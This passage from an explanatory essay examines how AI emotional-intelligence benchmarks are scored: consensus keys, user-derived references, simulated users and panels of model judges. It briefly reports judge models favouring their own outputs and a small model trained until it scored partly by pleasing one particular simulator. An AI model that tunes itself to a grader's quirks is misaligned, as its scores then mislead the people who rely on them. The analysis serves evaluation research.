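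| Predicted shares (%) | Proportion scoring (higher is better) | Squared differences (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 15, 5 | 0.365 | 0 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 0.115 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.49 | 0.326 |

The overconfident prediction ranks first under proportion scoring and last under squared differences. The human shares must be fairly precise for this to work. With 100 raters, an observed share of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can predict how a population divides, not that it can predict a particular person's answer.

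The test also has to use the right population. GPT-5's large lead over Americans at predicting norms mostly disappeared in the study of 90 societies. A separate key for each society reveals such differences, whereas a pooled key can favour whichever group supplied the most raters.

### Two models with the same total

Suppose an expert panel has set the key for a new 100-item test. The keyed answer is also the most popular one among people on 80 items but not on the other 20.

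| Respondent | Correct on the 80 | Correct on the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal respondent | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Model A | 76 | 2 | 78 |
| Model B | 64 | 14 | 78 |

A leaderboard would show the two models tied, but on the 20 items where the majority answer differs from the key, Model A gets 10% right and Model B gets 70%. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 3% to 30% for A and from 48% to 85% for B, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

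For two models that score *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* such items, the approximate 95% interval for the gap is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

The next table shows how it narrows as the test-maker adds items, for a large gap and a smaller one.

| Items on which majority and key differ | Interval when scores are 10% and 70% | Interval when scores are 50% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
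| 10 | 26 to 94 points | −22 to 62 points |
| 20 | 36 to 84 | −10 to 50 |
| 50 | 45 to 75 | 1 to 39 |
| 100 | 49 to 71 | 7 to 33 |

Twenty items are therefore enough to distinguish a model that nearly always follows the majority from one that usually doesn't. A test would need about 90 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that follows the majority 50% of the time and one that follows it 70% of the time. The formula treats the two models' results as unrelated, so the true interval is somewhat narrower if both tend to do badly on the same items. Running each model many times doesn't help much, because the uncertainty comes mostly from having few items.

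Getting the key right takes the most work, because its errors are concentrated in the items where it differs from the majority answer. Suppose the panel made a mistake on four of the 100 items, and the majority was right on all four. Those four are then among the 20 items where the key and the majority differ, so an error rate of 4% for the whole test becomes 20% for the items that matter most. A second panel that hasn't seen the key should answer these 20 items before anyone draws conclusions from them.

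Model B also missed 16 of the 80 ordinary items, four times as many as Model A. If it often chose answers that would suit a story with a twist, it may be treating ordinary situations as exceptions, like the early reasoning model that treated every character as mistaken.

### Tests built on conversations

A multiple-choice item ends when the test-taker answers, but in a conversation the user can object, and a wrong first guess may do little harm if the model notices and corrects it. Several benchmarks from 2026 test this, but their answer keys come from very different sources.

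*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) took its reference answers from the users. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots on assigned topics such as money, politics and friends. They recorded their moods before and after, then went through each conversation turn by turn, marking what they had felt, what the chatbot had done and what they would have preferred. The chatbot used this feedback to write a second version of each reply, and the user wrote a third. The user then compared the three versions in pairs. The benchmark later tested how well eleven models could predict the users' answers from the conversations.

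Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies a user preferred, but it was right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the eleven models tended to rank the replies in the opposite order from the users, possibly because users liked the reply they had written themselves, while the models preferred polished machine-written text. The result for Claude Opus 4.6, which came second, fits this explanation because it was the only model that slightly favoured human-edited replies over its own drafts. The success of Opus 4.7 doesn't fit it.

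Opus 4.7 came last on another measure, predicting users' yes-or-no answers about the behaviour they wanted (77%, compared with 83% for Mistral Large). These percentages need a modal-respondent baseline. If nearly everyone wants the chatbot to acknowledge their feelings, for example, a model could get many of these questions right without learning anything about the user.

One part of the study comes close to testing whether models can adapt to an individual. The researchers gave the models each user's psychological profile and mood before the conversation, and most did no better overall. This is some evidence that the models rely on a general idea of what users want, although a personality score may not help much in predicting which reply someone would like on a particular day.

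The human check is too small to show how the models compare with people. Three people tried to predict the users' answers in seven conversations. Their accuracy in picking the preferred reply ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 72%, which is better than the best models. Having only eleven users is a more serious limit. All eleven models were worse at tracking the feelings of users with a mental health diagnosis, but there were only five such users. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so one or two unusual users could have produced this result in every model. Lubrano and colleagues have also published the conversations and answers. They ask developers not to train on them, but can't enforce this.

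*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cost of recruiting users by having another model play the user. The test has 213 scenes of four kinds: comforting someone, building rapport, repairing trust after the model's own mistake, and holding a boundary under pressure. After each reply, the simulated user updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed a starting point, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure for each scene, another model adjusted them, and the researchers checked the test scenes by hand.

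The score depends on how far the user moves between these points. Suppose anger starts at 80, with 30 as the good outcome, and ends at 55. That is halfway to the good outcome, so it scores 0.5. If the relationship starts at 20, with 0 as failure, and ends at 10, that is halfway to failure and scores −0.5. The average is 0 because the model calmed the user but lost goodwill in equal proportion.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test with two different models as the simulated user. They also collected more than 4,000 comparisons in which people acted out the same scenes with two unnamed models and chose the one that handled the scene better. The table gives the ranks of six of the 15 models.

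| Model | Qwen3-Max plays the user | DeepSeek-V4-Pro plays the user | People play the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Each simulator ranked its own model eight places higher than the other simulator did. With these self-ratings excluded, the two simulators' rankings correlated .93 with each other. Qwen's rankings correlated .82 with people's, and DeepSeek's correlated .70. Zhu and colleagues take this as support for the test.

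But two small, weak models came last on all three lists, which raises every correlation. Without them, the published scores give correlations of about .87 between the two simulators, and about .71 and .52 between each simulator and people. The simulators agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, as you would expect if they shared some preferences that people lack. These figures are rough because each comparison includes only 11 or 12 models. Based on sampled dialogues, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people liked Gemini's habit of siding with the user ("let's figure this out together") more than the simulators did.

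Every model scored below zero for holding a boundary, meaning the simulated user ended up worse off than before the conversation. That could be a real weakness in the models, or the simulated users could be more stubborn than real ones. The human comparisons can't settle this because they show only which of two models did better, not whether either one helped.

A model can also learn to score well with a particular simulator. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with Qwen3-Max as the user, its score on the test rose from −22.4 to 22.4, above GPT-5.4's 21.4. With DeepSeek as the user, the trained model scored 16.6, up from −23.7 before training but below GPT-5.4's 22.7. Some of what it learned clearly carried over to the other simulator, but about six points of its apparent strength depended on which simulator played the user.

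Making the simulated user more lifelike doesn't solve this. The user in *EmoHarbor* (2026) has a private inner state that shapes what it says, and human judges who compared 50 dialogues found it more human-like than simpler versions. But a simulator can talk like a person and still respond as if comforted by replies that wouldn't comfort a person.

### When models do the scoring

Open-ended replies have no answer key, so many tests use a language model as the judge. The original *EQ-Bench* compared a model's ratings with Samuel Paech's. According to the EQ-Bench website, models in version 3 play out difficult scenes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares their replies in pairs on eight criteria, including empathy, insight and fit with the audience. The comparisons produce a chess-style rating.

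EQ-Bench now covers much more of what a chatbot does, but it relies on one model's opinion instead of one man's. Its documentation warns that the single judge may be biased. Users can choose a different judge, and Zhu and colleagues report results with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Anyone comparing two scores therefore has to check that the same judge produced both.

Using a model as the judge can unintentionally reintroduce consensus scoring. The judge was trained on much the same text and human ratings as the models it grades. If raters prefer familiar replies, as Zhang and colleagues found, the judge probably scores those replies higher too. Someone who dislikes sympathy might want a blunt list of steps, but a judge that favors what most people like will mark that reply down, just as a consensus key marks down a perceptive respondent whose answer is unusual.

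Using many judges makes the resemblance closer. In *Language Model Council* (2024), Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had 20 models write a test, take it and grade one another. Each model expanded five short scenarios into detailed personal dilemmas, making 100 in all. In one scenario, a woman's brother is being bullied and has begged her not to tell their parents. All 20 models replied to every dilemma, and all 20 judged the replies by comparing them with a fixed reference model's replies. The council is a crowd of models, so a reply scores well if it appeals to many of them.

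The council's ranking of nine of the models correlated .92 with a ranking from 102 human raters. But any two people agreed about which reply was better only 52% of the time, and the council agreed with individual people about as often. If people were choosing between two replies, a 60–40 split on every pair would produce this level of agreement (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). The council's ranking could therefore match the majority's preferences but give little information about the large minority who preferred something else.

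The judges also favoured practical, clear and structured replies, which a test-maker might not want to reward. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose replies averaged 115 words, came last, while its predecessor averaged 228 and came fourth. Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves more highly than the council did, but excluding those votes hardly changed the ranking.

Adding judges removes individual quirks but not shared ones. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes contain about as much information as

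*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of .206 among ten judges, which makes them worth 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found .391 among nine, making them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were unrelated. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. These studies used general tasks, and the correlation for emotional ones could be higher or lower.

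Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably fix this, and asking one judge many times is worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the correlation within juries of copies of a single Qwen model was at least .94, so a whole jury gave barely more information than one vote. Padding and the order of the replies affected stronger judges less, but some bias remained.

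Shared errors also make results look too certain. When Zhao and colleagues counted every vote in the council separately, they could confidently distinguish 90.5% of model pairs. When they first combined the votes on each comparison into a majority decision, they could distinguish only 73.7%. Part of the difference may come from treating votes that partly repeat one another as separate evidence.

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately rely on agreement among judges. They argue that human ratings of emotional support are too inconsistent to use as a standard, with correlations of about .45 between raters. Their five judge models reached about .84 as a group. But the judges' scores correlated only about .40 with people's ratings of real support conversations, or .15 by a measure that handles tied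 ratings better. The models may agree more because they judge quality more accurately, or just because they favor similar responses. When people disagree about what comforts them, averaging out their differences doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate.

Some of Huang and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on agreement. They built artificial examples of good and bad behaviour and predicted how the scores should differ, and 13 of the 16 predictions were correct. They also scored each skill separately, which revealed a problem that was hard to see in the average. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, restraint in giving advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the overall score fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its restraint by 3.46 points, so the model could hold back when asked.

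Comparisons with experts are the best evidence against the worry that judge models merely reproduce popular opinion. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that models agreed with experts more than crowdworkers did on every aspect of empathy where the experts substantially agreed among themselves. A judge that merely reproduced popular opinion shouldn't be closer to the experts than the crowd is. But experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour, such as whether a reply contains a question, and less about more subjective qualities, which are harder to judge against any standard.

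Other comparisons give mixed results. Bavaresco (2025) tested 11 models against human judgments in 20 datasets and found that the models' reliability varied widely with the model, the property being judged and the expertise of the human judges. In *AEQ-Bench* (2026), models that judged spoken replies agreed with people on general quality but were unreliable on finer details of vocal expression. A model that judges one quality well therefore needs to be checked against human judgments again before anyone uses it to judge another.

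For a system meant to help individuals, that check should include cases where the user's preference differs from most readers'. AttuneBench comes close to this, because it asks models which reply a particular user preferred. The best model scored 65%. A judge with that accuracy could detect broad differences between chatbots over many conversations, but it would often be wrong about which reply suited the person in a single conversation.
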